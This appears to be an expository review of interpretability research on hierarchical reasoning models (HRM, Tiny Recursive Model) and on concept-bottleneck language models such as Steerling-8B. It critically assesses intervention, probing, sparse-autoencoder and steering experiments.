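Sharing one network explains only a small part of the Tiny Recursive Model's lead over HRM. HRM's training traces errors back through only the last update of each module, while the Tiny Recursive Model's training traces them through a full cycle of updates. When the Tiny Recursive Model was trained with only the last updates traced, as in HRM, it scored 56.5%, almost the same as HRM.

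These comparisons show that the planning module adds little accuracy on these puzzles. The networks may still plan, since a model can plan without a planning level, as Gemma-3-27B does with rhymes. The comparisons also don't show what the high-level state contains in a network that has one.

### A draft answer instead of a plan

Jolicoeur-Martineau proposes a plainer account of the two states, in which $z_H$ is the current answer in vector form and $z_L$ is a "latent reasoning feature" that works somewhat like a written chain of thought. Without $z_L$, a model would have no record of how it reached its current answer, and without $z_H$, it would have to store the answer among its intermediate results. This account explains why two states might help without assuming that one is more abstract than the other.

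Her evidence is an example in which the output network turns $z_H$ into a sensible Sudoku grid but not $z_L$. This evidence is weak on its own because the output network was trained to decode $z_H$. The low-level state could hold the same digits in another format, and it largely does. By the last segment, Rodrigues and Kang's linear probes identified the digit currently in a cell with 98.9% accuracy from the high-level state and 90.9% from the low-level state.

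Interventions distinguish the states much better than decoding does. Rodrigues and Kang set one state to zero, or replaced it with the state from a different puzzle at the same point in the computation. Sudoku results are changes in the percentage of correct cells, including the clues. Maze results are changes in the percentage of outputs with a valid path from start to goal.

| Intervention | Sudoku, high-level | Sudoku, low-level | Maze, high-level | Maze, low-level |
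|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero at every segment | −19.3 | −19.3 | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Zero at the last segment only | −26.0 | −1.0 at most | −38.5 | −4.5 at most |
| Swap at segment 4 | −60.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −43.2 |
| Swap at the last segment | −66.7 | −0.1 | −26 | −43 to −56 |

Zeroing either state throughout lowers HRM's Sudoku accuracy from 81.8% to 62.5%, so that test alone would suggest that the states matter equally. The lower accuracy is close to the 61.9% that the single-pass transformer reached. Perhaps HRM needs both states to carry its progress forward, and zeroing either one limits it to about one pass's worth of work.

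Zeroing a state only once has different effects. Zeroing the low-level state once has little effect, while zeroing the high-level state once lowers the score by 6.8 points at the first segment and by 26 at the last. Later zeroing does more damage because it destroys more of the answer and leaves less time to rebuild it.

The swaps are the best evidence for Jolicoeur-Martineau's account. Replacing HRM's high-level state with one from another puzzle moved its output towards that puzzle's solution and even overwrote some of the original puzzle's clues. A swap at the last segment reduced accuracy from 78.3% to 11.6%. This is roughly the accuracy expected if HRM were returning the other puzzle's answer, since two unrelated Sudoku solutions agree in about one cell in nine (11.1%).

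Rodrigues and Kang ran two further tests of how the draft changes over time. When they froze the high-level state after the first segment, accuracy dropped by 9.1 points. Freezing it at segment 4 reduced accuracy by only 2.0 points, so most of the useful changes had happened by then. Freezing the low-level state made almost no difference. Moving a later high-level state of the same puzzle into segment 2 improved accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points, and moving an earlier one into the last few segments reduced it by 0.2 to 0.6. These effects are small but in the direction expected if the draft gradually improves.

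Rodrigues and Kang call the high-level state a "dynamic plan" in one caption, but a draft answer is not a plan in the usual sense. A plan for a Sudoku might specify which box to work on next, or which digit to try and withdraw if it fails. To look for such a plan, researchers could compare two moments when the draft grid is the same but the next change is different. If swapping the high-level states also swapped the next changes, the states would contain something beyond the draft.

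### Mazes reverse the roles

In mazes, the low-level module seems to hold the route, although its designers built it to handle detail rather than planning. Replacing its state with one from another maze lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points at every tested segment from the fourth onwards. The same swap at the high level had almost no effect until the last segment. For most of the computation, the low-level state therefore looks more like a plan than the high-level state does.

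Rodrigues and Kang suggest that the difference comes from the task. HRM receives the whole maze at once and finds most of the route almost immediately. The share of outputs with a valid path rises from 24.7% after the first segment to 88.7% after the second, then levels off near 93%. This leaves little for the later segments to improve, and freezing either state had only small effects.

The low-level state also does not behave as one would expect if it stored the route. Zeroing it once never lowered performance by more than 4.5 points, but overwriting it with another maze's state lowered performance by about ten times as much. This is probably because the network can rebuild a missing route from the high-level state and the puzzle, which enters at every low-level update, while a wrong route leads to errors.

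The evidence for this argument is weaker in mazes than in Sudoku. In Sudoku, the other puzzle's content appeared in the output, but in mazes the main result is that valid paths disappeared, which any badly mismatched state might cause. It would help to measure how many cells of the other maze's route appear in the output, and to repeat the swap with a shuffled state of the same size.

The choice of measure matters too. Zeroing the high-level state throughout changed less than 1% of the cells in a maze, because most cells are walls or open floor that the network only has to copy. Cell accuracy alone would therefore suggest that neither state did much, even though a single wrong cell makes a path useless.

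Rodrigues and Kang tested one released network for each of these tasks, so the roles may depend on the task, as they believe, or on chance differences between training runs. Repeating the swaps on several Sudoku networks trained from different random starts would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, the diagram of HRM was the same for both networks, so an auditor could not have used it to determine which state to watch.

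### Constraints that are readable but apparently unused

A person would expect a Sudoku solver to use a few concepts, such as a digit appearing twice in the same row. Rodrigues and Kang trained linear probes to detect such conflicts from HRM's states. At the last segment, probes on the high-level state detected conflicts in rows, columns and boxes with 88.3%, 87.8% and 87.5% accuracy. Probes on the low-level state scored within half a percentage point of these figures. The swaps had revealed a large difference between the two states, but the probe accuracies did not reflect it.

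Some of the probe scores are less impressive when compared with a baseline that always gives the most common answer. About 82% of HRM's final Sudoku cells are correct, and the probes for cell correctness scored 82.5% and 83.3%. About 93% of its final maze outputs contain a valid path, and the probes for path validity scored 95.7% on the high-level state and 92.1% on the low-level state. If the probes' test examples had the same proportions of correct cells and valid paths, these probes did little or no better than always answering "yes". The accuracy for conflicts could have the same problem, depending on how many cells were in conflict.

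The three conflict probes also had nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95. This direction probably indicates that something is wrong, without distinguishing a repeated digit in a row from one in a column. Retraining a probe gave a somewhat different direction each time, with a similarity of about 0.71 between runs.

To find out whether HRM uses these directions, Rodrigues and Kang removed them. For a probe direction $\hat w$ of length 1, they replaced each state vector $z$ with

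$$z - (z \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w,$$

which leaves nothing for that probe to read. On both Sudokus and mazes, the effect was small and comparable to that of removing random directions. The network contains information about the constraints in a form a simple classifier can use, yet deleting that form does no particular harm.

This result does not prove that HRM ignores conflicts. Each intervention removes one direction out of 512, and the others may carry the same information. The network could also detect a conflict again from the digits in its draft. A much stricter test would be to repeatedly train a new probe and remove its direction until no probe succeeds. The direction a probe uses to read a feature can also differ from the one the network uses to represent it, as in the example with niceness and kindness.

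### Sparse features and a missing comparison

Rodrigues and Kang also trained sparse autoencoders on HRM's states, typically with 2,048 dictionary entries. For each task, they removed the 50 entries with the strongest activity and compared the damage with that from removing 50 random entries:

| Task and measure | Top 50 removed | Random 50 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, correct cells | −3.63 | −3.40 |
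| Maze, valid paths | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| ARC-AGI-2, correct colours | +1.27 | +1.28 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. In Sudoku, removing the top 16 entries hurt performance slightly more than removing 16 random ones (3.08 points against 2.13), but this gap disappeared with larger sets. No entry represented a single constraint. The entry that best matched conflicts within a box correlated almost equally with them (0.41) and with another tested property (0.40).

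Rodrigues and Kang infer that HRM spreads its computation across the whole state instead of relying on a few features. That may be true, but the removal test doesn't strongly support it. To remove an entry, they encode the state with the autoencoder, set the entry to zero, and decode the result. Even with nothing removed, the decoded state would differ a little from the original, and this error alone could reduce accuracy.

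Two details suggest that it does. First, in one dictionary, 704 of the 2,048 entries were never active and another 1,095 were active less than 0.1% of the time. Only 227 were active more than 1% of the time, so a random set of 50 entries would include about five or six of them. Removing such a set should be nearly harmless, yet it reduced accuracy as much as removing the most active entries. Second, removing 32 entries reduced Sudoku accuracy by about 12 points, more than three times the reduction from removing 50.

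The most useful control would be to encode and decode the state without removing anything. Until someone compares the results with that baseline, the equal damage from removing top entries and random entries could mean that HRM's features are all similarly important, or that the autoencoder caused most of the damage.

A second experiment leaves the same question open. To test whether HRM's training shortcut had prevented clear features from forming, Rodrigues and Kang trained one HRM with the shortcut and one that traced errors through every update within a segment. Removing 50 entries lowered the first model's score by about 1.5 points and the second's by nearly 30. The second model's drop was almost the same for top entries (29.64 points) and random entries (29.63), which again makes the autoencoder's own error a plausible cause.

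### The case for keeping two states

HRM's hierarchy may make the model easier to study, even if it does little for accuracy. Rodrigues and Kang argue that the two states are causally separable and that researchers can intervene on each separately. They therefore see the split as an "inductive bias for interpretability", a design choice that favours networks people can understand.

The Sudoku swaps support part of this. A single, known location holds the draft answer, HRM's own output network can decode it after every segment, and replacing it changes the answer predictably. Such a location would be useful to someone auditing a large language model. For the draft answer as a whole, the high-level state passes the first and third of the four tests, because it contains the draft and the network uses it. The result is much less encouraging for single concepts, such as a conflict in a row.

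It is less certain that the second state is responsible for the benefit. The single-state transformer also updates its state repeatedly and produces a draft after each update. It might respond to swaps just as predictably, but nobody seems to have run that comparison. The clean separation between the two states also depends on the intervention, because zeroing one throughout a Sudoku had the same effect as zeroing the other. An auditor would at least have to repeat the swaps on every newly trained network before assuming that either state has a particular role.

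### Local changes in the "global" module

If the high-level module planned globally while the low-level one worked locally, a change to one high-level vector should affect distant parts of the grid. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, tested this by adding noise to the vector of one cell $v$ and measuring the resulting change $A(u,v)$ at every cell $u$. Their score is the share of the total change that stays in the neighbourhood $N(v)$:

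$$L(v) = \frac{\sum_{u \in N(v)} A(u,v)}{\sum_u A(u,v)}.$$

For a maze, the neighbourhood is the cell and the cells next to it along the path. For Sudoku, it is the surrounding box of nine cells, and for the ARC puzzles, it is the connected object that contains the cell.

In both HRM and the Tiny Recursive Model, changes at the high level stayed at least as local as changes at the low level on all three kinds of puzzle. The difference was largest in the Tiny Recursive Model's mazes, where 58% of a high-level change stayed in the neighbourhood, compared with 3.2% of a low-level change and 2.6% expected by chance. This model uses the same network for both states, so the difference must come from their positions in the loop. The difference was much smaller in its Sudokus, at 19.3% for high-level changes and 15.4% for low-level changes, with 11.1% expected by chance.

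Miyanishi and Morimura conclude that "a label does not determine the spatial reach of an update", but they don't simply reverse the labels. In mazes, a change carried forward by HRM's high-level state spread more widely over later cycles, so each update to that state could be local and still eventually spread information across the grid. Removing single sparse features from HRM also gave a different result from adding noise, with more of the local features at the low level.

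How far a vector's effects spread across the maze does not show how abstract it is. A high-level vector that marks its cell as part of the final route affects mainly that cell, but computing it requires information about the whole maze. A vector for the puzzle's overall brightness would affect every cell but would not be a plan. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the spatial reading of "high-level", but little evidence about what the vectors represent.

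The study also included MTU3D, a model that locates objects in 3D scenes of rooms. Attention in its encoder layers favoured nearby objects, but restoring an object's state in these layers had no more local effect than expected by chance. A network's structure can therefore favour a kind of processing that interventions do not detect.

### Sudden solutions and false answers

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that the error on a single Sudoku puzzle usually dropped quickly to a plateau, stayed there for many segments, and then either fell to zero almost at once or never reached zero. Their average over all test puzzles was still smooth, like the other average results for Sudoku, which suggest a draft that improves a little with each segment. If ten puzzles are each solved suddenly, but at ten different segments, their average improves in ten small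 steps.

Rodrigues and Kang's freezing results are also averages, so this changes how to read them. The high-level state still holds the draft, but in many puzzles it may hold nearly the same wrong draft for a long time before jumping to the right one. A jump could in principle complete a hidden plan. However, Ren and Liu found that HRM reached the right solution in one or two segments when its state started closer to that solution, but could get trapped when it started closer to a wrong one, and they compare this behaviour to guessing.

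The wrong drafts aren't arbitrary. Ren and Liu counted the conflicts in an output grid $\hat y$ as

$$E(\hat y) = \sum_{u}\sum_{d=1}^{9} \max\big(0,\ \text{count}(d,u) - 1\big),$$

where $u$ runs over the rows, columns and boxes, and $\text{count}(d,u)$ is the number of times digit $d$ appears in one of them. In an example they mapped in detail, the wrong resting point was a shallow minimum of this count. To reach the solution from there, the state had to pass through grids with more conflicts. HRM behaves here a little like a method that reduces conflicts and gets stuck, which would be surprising if constraints played no part in its computation. Ren and Liu say it would be premature to claim that the network actually minimises this quantity.

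The study treats both levels as one combined state, so it cannot show whether the planning level is involved in the jumps. A useful next step would be to swap the high-level and low-level states separately just before and after a jump, to see which one is enough to cause the jump.

### How far the puzzle models generalise

A network that had learned the rules of Sudoku should find an almost complete grid easy. Ren and Liu gave HRM grids with a single missing row or a single empty cell. It sometimes found the answer and then changed it to a wrong one, and it never solved some of the grids with one empty cell. On these simple puzzles, it kept a stable answer only about 75% of the time. This seems to be because its training data contained only very hard puzzles. When Ren and Liu added easier versions, the failures disappeared and accuracy on hard puzzles rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

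Renaming the digits tests even more directly whether a model uses an abstract rule. Exchanging every 3 and 7 in a Sudoku doesn't change the problem, so a solver that represented only "these two cells must differ" would do equally well on both versions. HRM often solves one version and not the other, although its training data included renamed puzzles. Ren and Liu gave it nine renamed copies of each puzzle and took a majority vote, which raised accuracy by 18.2 points. When they also used the easier training puzzles and votes from several training checkpoints, accuracy reached 96.9%.

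In an ARC puzzle, a person sees a few examples of a rule and then applies it to a new grid. HRM receives only the new grid and an identifier for the task, so it has to learn during training which transformation belongs to each identifier. ARC Prize points out that the model therefore cannot attempt a task whose identifier it has never seen. It must first be trained on that task's examples.

ARC Prize's tests suggest that HRM carries over relatively little from one task to another. The original HRM trained on examples from 960 tasks, including the 400 on which it was tested, and scored 41%. When trained on examples from those 400 alone, it still scored 31%. On the benchmark's hidden tasks, again after training on their examples, HRM scored 32% for the first version and 2% for the harder second version. ARC Prize found the 32% impressive for such a small model. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports 45%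 and 8% for the Tiny Recursive Model on the two versions.

High scores on these puzzles don't require a large network either. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Es'kin and Smorkalov, 2026) describes a related model that solved 85.4% of the hard Sudokus and 82.2% of the mazes with 0.26 million parameters, about a hundredth of HRM's. Its training included added terms that push the state towards a stable resting point. So better control of how the state settles may matter more for accuracy than a separate level for plans.

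Extending any of these findings to large language models would be risky. The puzzle networks work on fixed grids, with complete information and one correct answer to each problem, and they never learn words for what they are doing. Experiments on them are easy to run and give clear answers, which makes the networks useful for testing whether a module's label matches its function. But they may be a poor place to look for human concepts of planning, because the tasks can apparently be solved without those concepts.

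### Plans with a written source

The plan vectors that Barrault and colleagues added to the Large Concept Model came from written topic descriptions, so researchers know in advance what each vector is supposed to hold. Researchers had to discover what HRM's high-level state holds, because HRM learned it only from finished grids.

The small gain in coherence over a model without plans doesn't show that the text follows the plan. The model may use the topic in its plan vector, or it may benefit mainly from the extra training signal or from knowing where paragraphs begin. A swap like the ones in the Sudoku work could test this. One could replace the plan vector for a paragraph about a hospital with one for a paragraph about a harbour, keep the earlier sentences the same, and check whether the next paragraph changes topic to match. If it did, that would be evidence that the model uses the topic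 in the plan, which a small difference in average coherence can't provide.

Hierarchical LeWorldModel, a system from July 2026, plans by predicting future states at two levels. Its best initial setting planned only one high-level step ahead. That step gives the lower level a target, which may well be useful, but it leaves the high level with no sequence of subgoals to order. Success in that setting is therefore not evidence that the model plans through a series of abstract steps. A better test would use tasks that need at least two subgoals in a particular order, and would check whether changing the first high-level step changes the actions that lead up to it while leaving the final goal unchanged.

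## Layers trained on named concepts

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model's training does not reward its high-level state for holding a plan, but designers can add such a reward. If the training data list the concepts in each input, a layer can have one unit per concept, and training can penalise every wrong unit. The Large Concept Model does this only in part, through plan vectors that came from written topics. A *concept bottleneck* also restricts the output to depend only on the named units. Training on named concepts is the strongest reply to doubts about designed levels, because it trains the layer to hold the concepts instead of assuming that it will.

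### From input to concepts to output

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck in 2020. It works in two steps:

1. A network $\phi$ reads the input $x$ and gives each named concept a score, usually between 0 and 1.
2. A second function $\psi$ computes the output from those scores alone.

Every training example needs the right answer $y$ and a list $c$ of the concepts present. Training then minimises two losses together:

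$$L = L_{\text{task}}\big(\psi(\phi(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{concept}}\big(\phi(x),\, c\big).$$

The first term penalises wrong outputs, the second penalises wrong concept scores, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In the original design $\psi$ is linear, so each concept adds its score times a fixed weight to the output.

This makes editing simple. Suppose a network decides whom to invite to a party, and niceness has a weight of 3. The network reads "Dave is nice." but scores niceness at only 0.2. A user who notices the mistake can set the score to 1, which raises the output by $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$ without retraining.

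If it works as intended, the design passes all four tests. The labels assign each concept to a known coordinate, and the output layer receives only the scores at those coordinates. But this depends on each score containing information only about the concept it is named for.

### Leakage

A score between 0 and 1 can encode more than a yes or a no. In *leakage*, the network encodes extra information in the score, and the output layer learns to use it.

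Suppose the party is at an office, so only nice colleagues should be invited, but "nice" is the only concept in the bottleneck. The four kinds of people below are equally common:

| Person | Label for "nice" | Score | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice colleague | 1 | 0.9 | invite |
| Nice relative | 1 | 0.7 | don't invite |
| Rude colleague | 0 | 0.1 | don't invite |
| Rude relative | 0 | 0.1 | don't invite |

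With a threshold of 0.5, the network's "nice" score correctly classifies everyone as nice or not. An output layer with a threshold of 0.8 also decides every invitation correctly. If the output layer received only the true labels, it could not distinguish nice colleagues from nice relatives, and its accuracy could not exceed 75%. The "nice" score therefore also contains information about who is a colleague.

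Training favours this arrangement because giving nice relatives 0.7 instead of 0.9 can lower the task loss by up to 0.35 but raises the average concept loss by about 0.06 (using the usual logarithmic loss). The concept loss would need a weight $\lambda$ above 5.5 for training to stop favouring the leak. Even then, the network could leak by using 0.90 and 0.89 with a steeper output layer, which would add less than 0.003 to the concept loss.

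Leakage also makes edits misleading. If Dave is a nice relative with a niceness score of 0.7, a user might raise the score to 1 just to confirm that he is nice, but the change would cause the network to invite him to the office party.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) on the problem that a unit can encode more than its label describes. It gives the example of a unit labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. A calculation of this unit's effect on the output may be correct even though the label is incomplete.

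As one remedy, Koh and colleagues trained the concept network separately and trained the output layer on the true concept labels. In the party example, the output layer would receive only zeros and ones, so it could not learn the threshold at 0.8. Accuracy would fall back to 75%, because the list of concepts is missing one that the task needs.

### What the labels leave out

Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Digging Deeper*, give a sense of how large that loss can be. They compare ordinary bottlenecks with *concept embedding models*, which represent each concept by a vector instead of a single score. These are the percentages of correct answers on five image datasets:

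| Dataset | Bottleneck | Concept embeddings | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-ADD (handwritten digits) | 23 | 92 | 94 |
| SHAPES | 78 | 89 | 89 |
| CUB (birds) | 65 | 76 | 80 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| PseudoKitchens-2 (kitchen scenes) | 60 | 59 | 63 |

On the digit task, both concept-based models recognised the supplied concepts almost perfectly, but the labels were coarse and did not include facts such as "the first digit is 5". The extra 69 percentage points must come mostly from information in the concept vectors that is missing from the labels. This is leakage by Madsen and colleagues' definition, although the architecture is designed to allow it.

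*Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) introduced a method that trains sparse autoencoders on the concept vectors to find narrower concepts hidden inside them. People can then edit these narrower concepts in a new model trained with them as additional labels. *Digging Deeper* extends the method to another level, so that "apple" can contain "red apple". On the digit task, the new model's scores for the withheld concepts ranked a positive example above a negative one about 94% of the time.

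Correcting the discovered concepts often improved the final answers, but for some concepts it had no effect or made the answers worse. Hill and colleagues say these exceptions need further investigation. The exceptions are also a reason to test the effects of edits as well as recognition, since a unit can recognize a concept accurately even if editing it doesn't improve the answers.

### Labelling a pretraining corpus

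A bottleneck for language needs a far larger list of concepts. Madsen and colleagues describe the largest attempt covered here, Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. It fills in masked tokens within a block of text and then moves on to the next block, instead of always predicting the next token.

People could not label its training data by hand, so Guide Labs built a system called Atlas:

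1. Software split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, typically of about 150 tokens. A language model from Mistral wrote 10 to 15 tags for each chunk.
2. A clustering program sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 groups. The Mistral model rated how coherent the groups were, which eliminated about 17,000, and named the rest. Merging near-duplicates left roughly 33,600 concepts.
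3. Guide Labs added short lists for tone, demographic references and alignment, for a total of 33,732. A smaller model learned to assign these labels and applied them to 11 billion chunks, or 1.5 trillion tokens.

Language models wrote the tags and the concept names, so Guide Labs checked whether a sample of the concepts made sense to people. Annotators first saw only the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and that they were incoherent in 17%. For 34 concepts, annotators then rated possible names from 1 to 5 without knowing where the names came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and the names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72 or less.

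This is decent evidence that Atlas names groups of words sensibly, though the sample is small. It does not test Steerling's vectors. The labels used in training were also noisier than one would expect from their names. A language model rated how relevant the labels were to their chunks, and the average was 3.50 out of 5 for labels derived from the original tags and 2.94 for those from the smaller model.

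### Steerling's additive design

Steerling's concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output. It splits the state $h$ at each token into three parts:

$$\bar h = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\text{named}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\text{unnamed}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

Each named concept has a score $k_i$ and a learned direction $K_i$. The unnamed concepts also have scores and learned directions, but they have no labels and there are many more of them. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is what is left of $h$ after subtracting the other two parts.

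The output layer is linear, so the score for any output token is the exact sum of the parts' contributions. The sum would still be exact if random directions replaced the $K_i$, so exact attribution does not show that the directions represent the concepts they are labeled with.

Because the remainder $\varepsilon$ is defined as $h$ minus the other two parts, $\bar h$ equals $h$. When the model is in use, the module therefore outputs the state it received, and information does not have to pass through the named concepts. If a user set a concept's score to zero and the module then recomputed the remainder, the remainder would cancel the edit, so editing a score works only if the remainder is held fixed.

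*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version of the module that had no remainder and passed only the named and unnamed parts to the output. This made the bottleneck stricter, although the unnamed part could still carry anything the labels did not cover.

In the newer design, training has to keep the unnamed remainder small. It randomly drops the remainder to discourage the model from relying on it, and trains the remainder to capture only what the true labels leave unexplained. Training also penalizes correlation between the remainder and the named part, but this penalty detects only linear relationships and does not separate the named concepts from one another.

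The concept labels apply to whole chunks, not to individual tokens. Training therefore combines the scores for concept $c$ across the chunk's masked tokens:

$$P(c \text{ in chunk}) = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t}).$$

The model can satisfy a label with one high score or with many low ones. With 150 masked tokens, a score of 0.01 at each gives a 78% probability that the chunk contains the concept. The loss therefore doesn't force the model to locate a concept within the chunk.

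To limit leakage, early training replaces the predicted scores with the true labels, as in Koh and colleagues' remedy. This happens less often as training goes on, so the language task can again influence the predicted scores. Madsen and colleagues track four measures of interpretability, but none directly tests for leakage.

They also say that the module "sidesteps superposition by construction" because every concept has its own direction, but separate directions can still overlap. The named concepts require two matrices with $33{,}732 \times d$ entries each, where $d$ is the width of the state. The whole module has about 4% of the model's eight billion parameters, so $d$ cannot be much above 4,700. More than 33,000 directions cannot all be perpendicular in that space, so concepts can still interfere with each other.

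### How much passes through the named concepts

The headline figure for Steerling is a concept contribution of 87.6%. It measures how much of the output score comes from concepts instead of the remainder. If $a$, $b$ and $r$ are the contributions of the named part, the unnamed part and the remainder, it is the average of

$$\frac{|a| + |b|}{|a| + |b| + |r|}.$$

The 87.6% figure combines the named and unnamed parts, so it is only an upper limit on the named share. If the named part contributed 1, the unnamed part 8 and the remainder 1, the figure would be 90%, even though the named concepts supplied a tenth of the total.

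The measure can also be misleading when contributions cancel. Contributions of 5, −4 and 1 also give 90%, but the final score is only 2, and half of that comes from the remainder. It would be more informative to remove the remainder and then the unnamed part, and measure how much worse the predictions become.

Steerling's average concept loss on new text was 0.002. Steerling may recognise named concepts well, but this figure doesn't establish that it does. Almost all of the 33,732 labels are absent from any one chunk, so a model can have a low loss without recognising any concepts. Atlas predicted about eight concepts per chunk in its own held-out test. If that rate is typical, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0023.

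Ismail and colleagues used a better measure, of how reliably a chunk that contains a concept scores above one that does not, and found that it stayed flat as models grew. Madsen and colleagues found that concept loss falls with more computation and concluded that larger models become more interpretable. The measures and designs differ, so both results could be right.

The best evidence that the directions match their names comes from the tokens they promote. For a sample of concepts, a language model rated how well the tokens most strongly promoted by $K_i$ fit the concept's label, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5. No loss directly trained this match, so the labels seem to have shaped the directions. Like any test based on top examples, this one can miss other things a direction does.

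The loss in ability appears moderate. Steerling scored within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The developer ran all of these tests, so it would be valuable for others to replicate them, especially those measuring leakage and the named concepts' own share.

### Steering with a named direction

To steer Steerling towards a concept, Madsen and colleagues rescale its direction to length 1 and add it to the states at masked positions, from a chosen layer onwards:

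$$h^{(l)} \leftarrow h^{(l)} + \gamma\, \frac{K_c}{\|K_c\|}.$$

They choose $\gamma$ separately for each concept, so that the strongest push on any output token is the same for all of them.

They argue that this is better than ordinary steering because the direction is part of the model rather than estimated after training. That is true at the concept module, but the edit begins in earlier layers, which may represent concepts differently. The edit also changes the state before the module computes its scores. Successful steering would therefore show that the direction is useful, but not that the named score caused the effect.

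Suppressing a concept reveals a side effect of overlapping directions. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the direction for "academic and commercial publishing" from the output scores, publishing words became less likely, but unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became *more* likely. Those words pointed away from the concept, so subtracting its direction raised their scores. The solution was to subtract only positive matches:

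$$\ell_v \leftarrow \ell_v - s\,\text{ReLU}\left(W_v \cdot \frac{K_c}{\|K_c\|}\right),$$

where $\ell_v$ is the score for token $v$, $W_v$ is its output vector and $s$ is the strength of the suppression.

The correction leaves unrelated words alone, but it acts much like a ban on certain words. It would make words about publishing less probable even if the model had drawn them entirely from the unnamed part. Ismail and colleagues likewise report a few cases in which an intervention removed an unwanted concept from the text. A stricter test would change one named score, hold the other parts fixed, and check that only the corresponding concept changed in the text.

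### Learned codes without labels

ConceptLM also has a vocabulary of "concepts", but nobody supplied their meanings. It cuts each four-token average into segments (12 in a typical small version) and matches each segment to the nearest of 64 learned vectors, or codes. Another part of the model predicts the next average as a weighted mixture of codes, so it doesn't have to select a single code.

This vocabulary is not necessarily more abstract than the text. With 12 segments, there are

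$$64^{12} \approx 4.7 \times 10^{21}$$

possible combinations, compared with about $6 \times 10^{18}$ possible strings of four tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Every string could have its own combination, with room to spare.

Liu and colleagues report that the largest GPT-2 version of their model averaged 45.1% on nine benchmarks, against 43.5% for an ordinary model with about the same number of parameters. But ContextLM, a similar model without a code vocabulary, averaged 45.0%. When Liu and colleagues added the concept module to Llama-3.1-8B and continued training, the average was 47.6%, against 47.5% for the original architecture trained on the same text. The codes themselves seem to add very little on these benchmarks.

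Liu and colleagues found that the model used nearly all of its codes, which rules out a common failure in which a few codes account for most of the use. In a small version of the model, average accuracy stayed between 40.0% and 40.4% as the number of codes per segment rose from 8 to 256. Average perplexity varied more, from a low of 63.0 with 16 codes to a high of 70.4 with 256. Liu and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a small set of codes is easier to predict and a large one can hold finer detail. This trade-off concerns how well the codes help prediction, and neither it nor the usage counts show what any code stands for. A direct test would be to collect the token groups that share a code and ask people what they have in common, much as Guide Labs did for Atlas.

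### Why design concepts, and whose

Shani distinguishes coarser units from human concepts but still argues for building concepts into models, because concepts found after training are not guaranteed to be stable, controllable or close to human categories. A designed concept has a known location in the model, which makes it easier to inspect and edit. Changing only the training target takes less work but leaves the architecture as opaque as before.

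Steerling illustrates the advantage of named concepts for stability across training runs. Researchers who compare sparse autoencoders must first work out which entries correspond. With two Steerling models, they could compare the two directions labelled "sports" and the text that activates them. Madsen and colleagues argue that the shared library gives every training run the same interface. The names would be the same, but researchers would need to test whether the functions are too, so Shani suggests extending studies of random seeds to bottlenecks.

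A list of named concepts, like an average of token vectors, can leave out who thanked whom. Shani points out that a bottleneck exposes meaningful units but doesn't guarantee that they combine by reusable rules. There is no shared benchmark for comparing designed concepts with those found after training.

Someone also has to choose the concepts. Shani warns that a fixed set may be easier to interpret but may erase distinctions the model would otherwise have learned. Atlas's concepts came from its documents and from one language model's tags, and 38% of them are scientific. People in another field or culture might divide the same text differently. Letting the model form its own categories avoids imposing a list, but ConceptLM shows that an outsider may learn little from those categories.

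Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) raise a deeper objection in their position paper *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary*. If a model makes distinctions for which people have no words, a better list of familiar concepts will not capture them. A strict bottleneck would discard those distinctions and lose accuracy. A looser one would keep them in an unnamed part, as Steerling can, or encode them in a named concept's score. Leakage should therefore be most likely where human vocabulary fits the task worst.

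This is a reason to doubt that labels can cover everything, but not that some can be accurate. Niceness may be a good concept for one decision even if the model also uses features without names. How many features fall outside existing vocabulary is an empirical question, and current evaluations can easily miss them. Hill and colleagues, for example, scored only the discovered concepts that matched one on a list prepared in advance. Some of the excluded concepts may be noise, but others could be real distinctions missing from the list.
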